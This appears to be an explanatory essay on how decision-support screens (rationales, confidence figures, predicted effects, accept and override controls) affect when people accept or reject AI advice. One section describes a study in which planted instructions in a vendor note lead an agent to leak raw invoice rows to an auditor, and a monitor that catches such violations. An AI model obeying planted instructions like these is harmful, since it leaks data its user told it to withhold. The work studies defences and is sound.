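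Green check marks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. A row of them looks like the result of an inspection, but the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if the record was wrong. In the first study, someone had already been misled this way when the record listed three items in a shopping basket that contained two.

Time was another constraint, since participants had about five minutes for each answer. A person approving an agent's next action usually has far less.

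### A faithful explanation that people could not read

The written reasons in the skin study were easy to read but had no connection to the model's decision. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) tested an explanation that reflected how the system made its decision but was hard to read. They watched seven people use a chatbot that recommends laptops. A "Why this ranking?" button below the recommendations opened a window with a chart and a written summary. Another click showed the exact numbers the system had used to rank the laptops.

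Schott and colleagues rated this explanation the most severe usability problem in the study, at 3 out of 4, and four of the seven participants had trouble with it. Its numbers were penalties for failing to match the user's wishes, so a higher number meant a worse laptop, which one participant found backwards. Another asked why the price had a penalty of 34%. The system had also inferred a storage requirement from the conversation and penalised laptops for not meeting it, although this participant had never asked for that storage.

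Participants still rated the tasks as easy and satisfying, and several liked the idea of a ranking explanation, so a satisfaction survey alone wouldn't have revealed the confusion. Since the study didn't include wrong recommendations or measure the quality of people's choices, it can't show whether the confusion led anyone to buy the wrong laptop.

Moving the explanation from its own window to the main screen would have saved a click, but the penalties would have puzzled people just as much. The storage penalty was useful, though awkwardly expressed, because it showed that the system had misunderstood what the user wanted. The message "I assumed you need at least 512 GB" would have given the participant the same information in words they could correct.

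### What makes a rationale checkable

People found errors most easily when the rationale conflicted with something they could see, as when the highlighted path ran through a wall of the maze. The asymmetric mole produced no such conflict because the stated reason was roughly true, even though the diagnosis was wrong. A reason that readers can check therefore helps them reject bad advice only if it would probably look false, or at least odd, when the advice is wrong.

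Whether a rationale looks odd depends on the reader. If it cites a mole's asymmetry, a dermatologist would want more evidence, knowing that many harmless moles are asymmetric, but a lay person can't tell how strong a sign asymmetry is. A rationale for lay people therefore has to rely on facts they can judge for themselves, such as whether the system has their age right or how much storage they need.

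The wording of the rationale on the dose screen also affects how much a doctor can check. The table gives four versions, with invented numbers. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys clear less of it.

| Rationale | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|
| "This dose suits the patient's clinical profile." | Nothing |
| "Kidney function has fallen since yesterday." | Whether it has, if she looks up the results |
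| "Creatinine rose from 1.0 yesterday to 1.8 mg/dL at 06:30 today." | Whether these are her patient's results, and whether they are recent |
| The same, with "Assumes no dialysis. No drug level available since Monday." | Also whether the assumption is right and the missing result matters |

The third version helps only if the results she compares it with come directly from the laboratory. If the dosing system had copied another patient's result into both, the two would match, just as the agent's check marks match its record.

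The last version takes longer to read, but it can help people catch errors that no reason for the dose could reveal. The aquarium answer was wrong because the agent never found one of the prices, and a list of the prices it did find would have looked fine. Participants in the agent studies praised the lists of assumptions and used some of them to find errors. However, none of these experiments tested assumptions separately from the rest of the display, and a system can list only the assumptions that its developers or the model can identify. A dosing system with no information about dialysis, for example, would not include the warning about it.

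## What does a confidence cue beside the control add?

A list of assumptions can help a doctor find an error in a recommended dose, but it doesn't show her how carefully to check for one. The 85% confidence figure on the dose screen might. To use it, she has to know how high the figure must be before she should accept the dose, and that depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do.

### How high is high enough?

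Let *p* be the chance that the dose is right. Compared with overriding, accepting a right dose gains *B* and accepting a wrong one loses *C*. The average gain from accepting is therefore *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and she should accept only when this is above zero, which means

**p > C / (B + C)**

Suppose B = 1 and C = 9, so the harm of accepting a wrong dose is nine times the benefit of accepting a right one. The threshold is then 90%.

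| Chance that the dose is right | Average gain from accepting |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 9 = 0 |
| 85% | 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 |
| 80% | 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.0 |

With these stakes, 85% confidence is a reason to override the dose or check it, even though it looks reassuring. If B and C were equal, the threshold would be 50% and the same 85% would be a reason to accept. If the screen shows only the percentage, the doctor has to work this out herself.

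Checking is often the best of the three options. Suppose a call to the pharmacist always reveals whether the dose is right and subtracts 0.2 on the same scale. At 85% confidence, calling gains 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65 on average, compared with 0 for overriding and −0.5 for accepting. Even at 95%, calling gains 0.75 and accepting only 0.5. The doctor should accept without a call only above about 98%, and override without one only below 20%. When errors are this harmful and checks this easy, the cue is mainly useful for identifying the doses she can safely leave unchecked.

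### When the number is wrong

These results hold only if the system's confidence is well calibrated. If the system shows 95% but only 80% of such doses are right, the doctor expects to gain 0.5 per dose but loses 1.0 on average, so she would do better to override every one. Underconfidence also does harm, though less in this example. If a dose marked 85% is really 95% likely to be right, she overrides it and gives up an expected gain of 0.5.

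A calibrated confidence number can still be useless. A system that gets 85% of doses right and prints 85% beside each of them is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor can't use that number to tell which doses to check.

Reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. One likely cause of language models' overconfidence is training on human preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain, according to work cited in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

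People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out often enough whether the system was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge the answer only from the confidence. After each of 50 rounds, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

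People working with an overconfident AI called 62% of its wrong answers correct in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. They adapted similarly well to an underconfident one. People found it much harder to adapt when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never really learned to.

A doctor gets far less feedback than this. She may not see the patient's drug level until the next day, and she never learns what would have happened with a dose she overrode. If the system shows 95% confidence in its doses but is right about 80% of them, there is a 38% chance that she will see at most one error in her first ten doses, which would give her little reason to doubt the 95%.

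### A threshold for security alerts

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, January 2026) proposes building the threshold into the screen. It is meant for analysts in security operations centres, who either escalate an alert for investigation or close it. Chowdhury and Tanvir treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should escalate whenever the chance of an attack is at least 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. She should therefore accept a suggestion to close an alert only if the alert is at least 91% likely to be harmless.

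The proposed screen shows the calibrated chance of an attack, a label for how uncertain that estimate is, and a recommendation based on the 9% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared it with two other screens on a public set of network traffic, using two standard detection models.

| Screen and assumed behaviour | Missed attacks (logistic regression) | False alarms (logistic regression) | Missed attacks (random forest) | False alarms (random forest) |
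|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown, escalate at 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence, escalate at 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Proposed screen, escalate at 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

These results are entirely simulated. Each row applies a fixed rule to the models' output, and no analyst saw any of the screens. Missed attacks fell because the threshold dropped to 9%, a change a computer could make without displaying anything. A planned study with 40 participants is meant to test whether a person who reads "12% chance of attack" would escalate the alert.

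The simulation also leaves out the tiredness that extra false alarms cause, although the paper describes it as a persistent problem in these centres. Under a safety rule, analysts escalate any alert labelled highly uncertain, even if it falls below the 9% threshold. The label did not affect the results because it applies only to chances between 45% and 55%, far above that threshold.

### Do people follow the number?

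*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) provides early evidence that a confidence score affects when people rely on a model. In the study, 72 online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose whether to keep their own prediction or use a model's. Some workers also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. These workers switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas workers who didn't see the score relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

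Nine more workers saw a chart of how each fact had contributed to the model's prediction. They switched about as often at low confidence as at high, like workers who saw no explanation. The claim that confidence calibrates trust better than explanations do is based on this comparison, which is weak evidence because each group had only nine people.

Neither the score nor the chart made final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people and the model finding the same cases hard. The threshold formula gives another possible reason. A right answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two, whoever had made the prediction. Accepting the model's prediction, compared with rejecting it, therefore gained seven cents if the model was right and lost seven if it was wrong. That makes the threshold 50%, and the model's confidence was never below 50%. So the score alone never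 gave workers a reason to reject the model's prediction, though it could help them judge how sure to be about accepting it.

Later studies give the 2020 finding mixed support. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident than the AI's prediction alone did, but no more accurate, which fits the 2020 result for explanations. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, goes against the 2020 finding. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

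Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had people choose meals for managing diabetes using one of six designs, with 18 people per design. For each of 20 questions, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it again with one added feature. Depending on the design, the feature was a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a request for the user's own confidence ratings, questions from the AI, or a chart of past performance.

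Suggestions shown on their own swayed people whether the AI was right or wrong. People changed a correct first answer to a wrong one 46% of the time when the AI was wrong, and corrected a wrong first answer 42% of the time when the AI was right.

Adding confidence levels significantly raised accuracy, and people became better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. But Chen and colleagues tested the change within each group, so the result doesn't show that confidence levels worked better than the other designs. The screen with confidence levels also included an estimate of the user's own confidence, which may have helped. Some users doubted the confidence levels, including one who wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level."

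### What people think 85% means

Such doubts are reasonable, because people can interpret the same percentage differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

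The doctor's threshold works only with the first of these meanings. If she reads 85% as "already checked", she will skip a check she should have made at that number. A phrase such as "about 85 in 100 recommendations like this one turn out to be right" would make this misreading less likely.

The team then showed 5,151 people one screenshot each of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The confidence cue was a high or low label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a speech bubble or a change of wording. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, a small difference given that the percentages were 55 points apart. When people learned that an answer was wrong, they lost more trust in the chatbot if it had expressed high confidence. However, the experiment measured impressions, and participants didn't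 have to accept or reject the answer.

Small changes in wording can matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". A high confidence number may also make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

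### One score or many highlighted words

A single percentage for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed cues with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model. The model was right on four of the eight. One group saw no cue, one saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and one saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

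| | No cue | One score | Score per step | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Underreliance | 17% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the cues made people more accurate. Highlighting significantly raised agreement with the model, by about as much when its answer was wrong as when it was right. People who saw a score for each step searched the web and opened links less often than those with no cue. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let them judge the answer without outside sources. But the scores were a poor substitute for checking, because they were often too high when the model was wrong.

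Highlighting had a different effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested 400 people on logic questions from a law school admission test and on estimating quantities in pictures. Highlighting reduced overreliance but did not improve reliance overall, and it slowed people down. A permanent disclaimer worked best on the logic questions and did not significantly increase the time people took. People also tended to gain more confidence when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), concludes that such friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

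One possible reason is that users may assume the system has checked everything it doesn't highlight. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for finding doubtful passages, warns of this. Methods that compare a model's repeated answers are especially likely to mislead users, because they give the lowest uncertainty when the model repeats the same false claim every time. If the system highlights an uncertain date in a patient's note but not a wrong kidney result, the doctor may check only the date.

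### Show a doubtful suggestion or hide it?

When the system's confidence is low, a designer can show the suggestion with a warning or, as in one design for patient intake, withhold it. The argument for withholding it is that people anchor on whatever they see, even when the confidence score beside it is low. In the dermatology study, lay people saw the AI's confidence with every diagnosis and still followed wrong ones.

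*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested withholding some of an AI model's predictions with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any of which a patient could have. They all did this for three patients without AI. For six more, one group saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions from this group to make the system more realistic. The table covers both kinds of prediction.

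| | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores did harm, and withholding them removed the extra unneeded treatments. But clinicians missed just as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong scores. Some may have taken the lack of a score for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 among the rest, though the study was too small to test this difference.

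Withholding had an advantage here that it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. In practice, errors have to be predicted from the system's confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's confidence was distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers. Using that confidence to decide which questions to leave to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

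The same study gives some support for showing low-confidence suggestions. On the questions where the model was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they were right 38.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model alone (37.7%). Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, its suggestions made no significant difference to people's accuracy, so people were not catching its errors. Withholding the suggestions would have prevented few mistakes here, and people would have missed many right answers.

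Both sides therefore have evidence, but none of these experiments compared showing a low-confidence suggestion with a clear warning against withholding the same suggestion. The better choice may depend on how people interpret a blank. In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, which Jabbour and colleagues cite, Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that withholding reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Participants saw either everything the AI had predicted or nothing, so they had no partial list to misread. A dose screen is closer to that case, since a doctor is unlikely to take a missing dose to mean that the patient needs no vancomycin. When a screen lists several possible diagnoses, a doctor could much more easily take a blank beside one of them to mean that the AI had ruled it out.

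## Does showing the predicted effect improve approvals and refusals?

A predicted effect can show a doctor how much harm a wrong dose would do, which a confidence percentage doesn't. If the screen forecasts the patient's drug level on both the new dose and the old one, she can see the likely effect of accepting or overriding the recommendation.

A rationale can be true even when the person would never want the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

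The request looks harmless because the user has approved this recipient, the agent has permission to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The agent could even truthfully explain that the auditor is waiting for a report. But clicking "approve" would send the auditor rows that the user had told the agent not to share. To see this, the user has to connect the attachment with an earlier step and with her instructions. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation. A *local* violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

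### Four prompts for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether an approval prompt could show users this connection. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled e-mail, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were harmless and six broke the user's restrictions, which gave 960 decisions in all.

Each volunteer used one of four prompts. The conventional one had a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, which the researchers call a ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the effect of approving.

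In the invoice case, the ledger began with the user's instructions, followed by the file's history and the pending transfer side by side. It displayed a statement directly above the buttons that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the approved auditor if sent. It highlighted the two steps behind this statement, which volunteers could open to check it. The ledger didn't label the action as breaking a rule, so volunteers still had to compare the effect with the instructions.

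| | Conventional | Exact details | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

The fuller prompts helped people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Between the first prompt and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points, while approvals of harmless ones fell by only 6. Written reasons were less useful in the mole study, where they made lay people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

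Most of that improvement came from adding information. Switching from the conventional prompt to the log accounts for 22.5 of the 31 points. Comparing the last two columns is a better test of showing predicted effects, because those prompts contained identical facts. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. The ledger probably helped, but the study is too small to rule out that it did nothing.

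People also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval for this difference only just excludes zero. They rated the two as about equally demanding, and both as far more demanding than the conventional prompt. Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger, which is mildly encouraging because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had found that a better-organised record of an agent's work made people more confident when they missed errors.

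The comparison tests how information is organised more than how far it is from the buttons, because both prompts showed all the facts on the approval screen and no version put the consequence behind a menu. The ledger also differed from the log in several ways, so the sentence above the buttons may not explain all of the improvement. The local violations give some reason to doubt that it does. They involved no history to piece together, yet unsafe approvals fell from 10 of 40 with the log to 7 of 40 with the ledger. In percentage points, that is nearly as large as the fall for cumulative violations, from 29 of 80 to 22 of 80. If the ledger had worked mainly by connecting a file to its past, unsafe approvals of local violations should have fallen less, but the numbers are too small for this to be more than a hint.

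The ledger showed no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that a small diagram of how the file was derived might work better. If an agent copies salaries into a spreadsheet, charts the spreadsheet in a slide and attaches the slide to an e-mail, a sentence stating that the slide "contains salary data" leaves out the steps someone would need to check that claim. Adding every step would turn the sentence back into a log.

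Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than most users will see. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the study. Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger would then stop about three more unsafe actions and block about 58 more harmless ones, and the typical decision would take 17 seconds longer. Ignoring the extra time, the ledger would be worthwhile if an unsafe action did more than about 19 times the harm of a needless refusal. Leaked invoices might well be that harmful, but a wrongly moved calendar entry probably wouldn't be. The approval rates would also change in practice, because people who see one harmless request after another get used to approving them.

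### When software has to find the consequence

The user study assumed that every consequence statement was correct. A real product would have to work out each statement before displaying it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actions directly and ignores the agent's account of them. To track where files came from, it treats each new file as derived from everything the agent read to make it. Before each consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instructions and classes the action as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its records are incomplete.

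The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an action would have broken the rules. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95% of the local violations but 86% of the cumulative ones, which people also find harder to see. When part of the record was missing, it caught only 64% of the cumulative ones.

When the monitor misses a violation, no sentence appears above the buttons. Users who have learned to look for one might then assume that nothing is wrong, just as some clinicians may have assumed that a patient didn't have the disease when the disease score was withheld. A confident but wrong sentence could be even worse. Hossain and colleagues did not test either case on people and call for a study that does.

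If a monitor is this good, it isn't obvious why the agent should ask a person. The researchers also tested the monitor with two small language models as the agents, letting it block every action it classed as a violation or unknown without asking anyone. Under attack, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs without the monitor, and in six and seven with it. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks when the monitor was on. The monitor let through roughly one in ten of the unsafe actions that the agents proposed, whereas volunteers with the best prompt approved about one in four. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is loose, but it favours the monitor over the human reviewers.

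Hossain and colleagues would have the monitor block clear violations and send unknown cases to the user, with a note of what evidence is missing. This seems sensible, since the user may know things about those cases that aren't in the monitor's records. It would also allow some legitimate work that is lost when the monitor blocks every unknown case. One agent completed 87% of its harmless tasks with no monitor. It completed 83% when the monitor blocked all violations and unknown cases, and only 77% when part of the record was also missing.

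### Moving the consequence beside the instruction

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did run into the problem of distance with *Foresee*, a headset display they built to guide people through unfamiliar tasks with text, arrows and generated videos. It can also show what would go wrong if the user made a particular mistake. For example, one warning shows a picture of the unwanted result of putting soda in a cocktail shaker, next to a question about what would happen if someone did.

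Six people tried early versions while mixing a drink, playing a survival game and painting an apple on a tablet. During the tasks, only one of the first four opened the optional material about mistakes, and only once. One of the four also ignored an optional comparison of methods, saying it seemed useful but wasn't something to think about while working. The designers then removed most of the extra controls and kept the warning in view. Both people who tried that version said they checked the warning before acting. Two people are too few to show that placement made the difference, but the designers concluded that consequences should appear beside the current instruction without a further click.

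The researchers then tested the finished system with 24 people. Each person did three tasks, one with ordinary guidance, one with added videos and one with the full Foresee display, so only eight people used each version for any given task. Across the three tasks combined, people's performance and their understanding afterwards did not differ significantly between versions. The positive results come from an exploratory analysis of the painting task.

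| Digital painting | Ordinary guidance | With videos | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed correctly, no recorded error | 47.1% | 62.5% | 82.7% |
| Steps with an error, corrected or not | 36.5% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| Quiz score afterwards | 66.7% | 54.2% | 75.2% |

Foresee did significantly better than ordinary guidance on the first measure and than the video version on the quiz. No other difference in the table was significant, and the quiz result is no longer significant if the correction for multiple comparisons covers all three tasks (p = 0.11). In the survival game, the Foresee group had the lowest average quiz score of the three groups. The full display also gave an overview of the steps and required people to choose between methods, so the painting results can't be attributed to the warnings alone.

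Keeping a consequence in view did not always make it useful. One participant saw no connection between the warning and their problem, and wanted to know which setting to change. Others matched the target picture without understanding what they could do with it later. Sun and colleagues give the example of adding a sun to a digital landscape. The sun looks the same on the background layer as on its own layer, but moving it disturbs the sky if it is on the background layer. A picture of the immediate result would not show this difference, so they recommend showing a later moment when it appears.

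The forecast on the dose screen follows this advice. The patient's drug level might be acceptable tonight on either dose, and the doctor can see why the choice matters only from tomorrow evening's level. However, Foresee's users were learning to carry out correct instructions, so none of them was given a wrong recommendation to reject.

### Plans, reasons and forecasts

Military researchers have come closer to testing that. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out a model of what an autonomous agent should show the person supervising it. The model draws on the engineer Mica Endsley's theory that situation awareness consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

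The model has a level of information to support each of these. The first level covers the agent's goals and plan, the second its reasons, and the third the predicted consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty about them. On the dose screen, the recommended 750 mg belongs to the first level and the line about the kidneys to the second. The forecast and the 85% both belong to the third, so it is hard to tell from experiments on that level which of the two caused any effect.

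Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the plan and its predicted outcome. A designer who followed this would put the predicted outcome beside the accept and override buttons and the rationale elsewhere. Nobody had tested the idea when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the field in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on the model. Participants commanded a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended one plan and a backup. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The table uses the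 rates Bhaskara reports, with the first column calculated from the increases she gives.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Reasons improved both acceptance and rejection, unlike the written reasons in the medical studies. The third display raised correct rejections by a further 14 points. People didn't take longer, and their workload didn't increase. Rejection was fairly easy here because the agent had already supplied the alternative.

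But the third display is weak evidence that showing predicted effects helps. According to Bhaskara, it added a statement of uncertainty, for example that the agent didn't know how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. That is more like the list of assumptions on the dose screen than the forecast. The statement gave participants something specific to compare with their intelligence messages, which may be why they caught more errors.

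A follow-up experiment separated forecasts from uncertainty. One display gave the plan and reasons, the next added forecasts, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the last added uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by researchers who work with the model, reports that people again performed best when they saw everything, but this time they took significantly longer to decide. Bhaskara complained that an earlier account of an experiment with the same three displays gave no statistics to show whether forecasts improved on reasons alone. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017), by the team behind the follow-up, cautions that showing uncertainty may make a system less usable and less trusted.

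Elsewhere, forecasts improved people's understanding more clearly than their decisions. In one study, participants watched a simulated robot carry supplies for a squad of soldiers, but had no recommendations to accept or reject. They predicted the robot's actions better when the display included its forecasts than when it showed only plans and reasons. Adding uncertainty did not help further. In another study, described by Bhaskara, participants planned a route for a team of soldiers, and some saw a bar graph of how each route would affect the team's total supplies. In one of the two experiments, those who saw the graph used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. Bhaskara concludes that forecasts and statements of uncertainty do not reliably improve performance once people have the reasons, and treats the unmanned-vehicle experiment as the exception.

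Adding more information can also cancel the benefit of an explanation. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations than without one. When it also gave the age of the report, for example one hour, the improvement disappeared. An hour-old report of fog can be a reason to turn or to carry on, and the display didn't help people decide which. A forecast such as "drug level 22 by tomorrow evening" would have the same weakness if the screen didn't also show the target range.

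### An outcome for each choice

A randomised trial with nurses used forecasts much like the one on the dose screen, with an outcome for each choice. Yao, Dunn Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption*, asked 203 American nurses to update the care plans of two imaginary palliative patients over three simulated shifts. A red button blinked when a plan might need changing, and clicking it opened one of nine recommendations.

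Every nurse read the same text, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw a table of the patient's projected outcome with and without the recommended action, and a third saw this comparison as a line graph. A fourth group received whichever format was meant to suit each nurse's score on a graph-reading test.

| | Text only | Text and table | Text and graph | Matched to test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
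| Recommendations adopted | 90% | 90% | 88% | 87% |
| Average time on care plans | 17.8 min | 20.5 min | 22.9 min | 21.9 min |

The projections did not raise adoption. Yao and colleagues suspect there was little room for an increase, because the recommendations were simple and nurses adopted nearly all of them in every format. Nurses with the lowest scores on the graph test also spent about 50% longer on the care plans with graphs than with text alone.

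The trial can't show whether projections help nurses refuse flawed recommendations, because all nine recommendations were based on evidence. A nurse who adopted them all without reading the projections would have looked like an ideal user. Yao and colleagues leave it to later research to find which formats would help nurses recognise a flawed recommendation.

A forecast may do little to expose a bad recommendation when both come from the same source. If the dosing system mistakenly uses another patient's kidney result, it will recommend the wrong dose and then predict, from the same result, that this dose will keep the drug in range. The invoice statement could expose a bad request because it came from a monitor with its own records, which the planted instructions that had misled the agent could not alter.

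A dosing system has no such second source, but laboratory tests can check its forecasts. The screen could show the system's last forecast of this patient's drug level next to the level the laboratory later measured. If the system had predicted 15 mg/L and the blood test found 24 mg/L, the doctor would have good reason to doubt the next forecast and the dose that came with it.

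## How should accept and override controls work when people see them many times a day?

The screen may make it harder for a doctor to override a suggested dose than to accept it, even when she has good reason to doubt it. Accepting usually takes a click, while overriding may take a typed reason, a new dose or a call to the pharmacist. On a busy ward, she may face this choice dozens of times in a shift.

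### Where the effort falls

The table shows what five controls would require of her on the dose screen.

| Control | Effort to accept | Effort to override |
|---|---|---|
| One click either way | A click | A click |
| Required reason for overriding | A click | A written sentence |
| Own decision before the advice appears | Working out a dose first | Working out a dose first |
| Editing the dose | A click | Working out and typing a new dose |
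| Escalating to a pharmacist | A click | A click, a wait and the pharmacist's time |

Asking the doctor to decide first is the only option that makes accepting much more work. It also makes overriding easier, because she already has another dose in mind if she disagrees.

The earlier formula for when to accept a dose can include this effort. Accepting a right dose gains *B* and accepting a wrong one loses *C*. If she counts the effort of accepting as *x* and the effort of overriding as *y*, on the same scale, she will accept when

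**p > (C + x − y) / (B + C)**

With B = 1 and C = 9, the threshold is 90% when accepting and overriding take equal effort. If overriding takes 0.5 more effort, the threshold falls to 85%, so she will accept some doses that she should have overridden. If accepting takes 0.5 more effort, the threshold rises to 95%. Adding equal effort to both doesn't change the threshold, but it still takes her time.

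A conscientious doctor wouldn't risk serious harm to a patient to avoid typing one sentence, but effort matters more when she is in a hurry. Of the 110 American primary care physicians who answered *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006), 80% said they were less likely to accept a computer's alerts when behind schedule, and 84% were at least 20 minutes behind at least some of the time. Accepting an alert often meant changing an order, so ignoring it was quicker.

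### Asking for a reason

The best-known test of requiring clinicians to give a reason is a randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing that Meeker, Linder and colleagues published in 2016. About half of American antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory infections are for conditions that antibiotics don't help, according to Medical Xpress' *Effectiveness of behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016). The researchers tried to reduce these prescriptions among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*.

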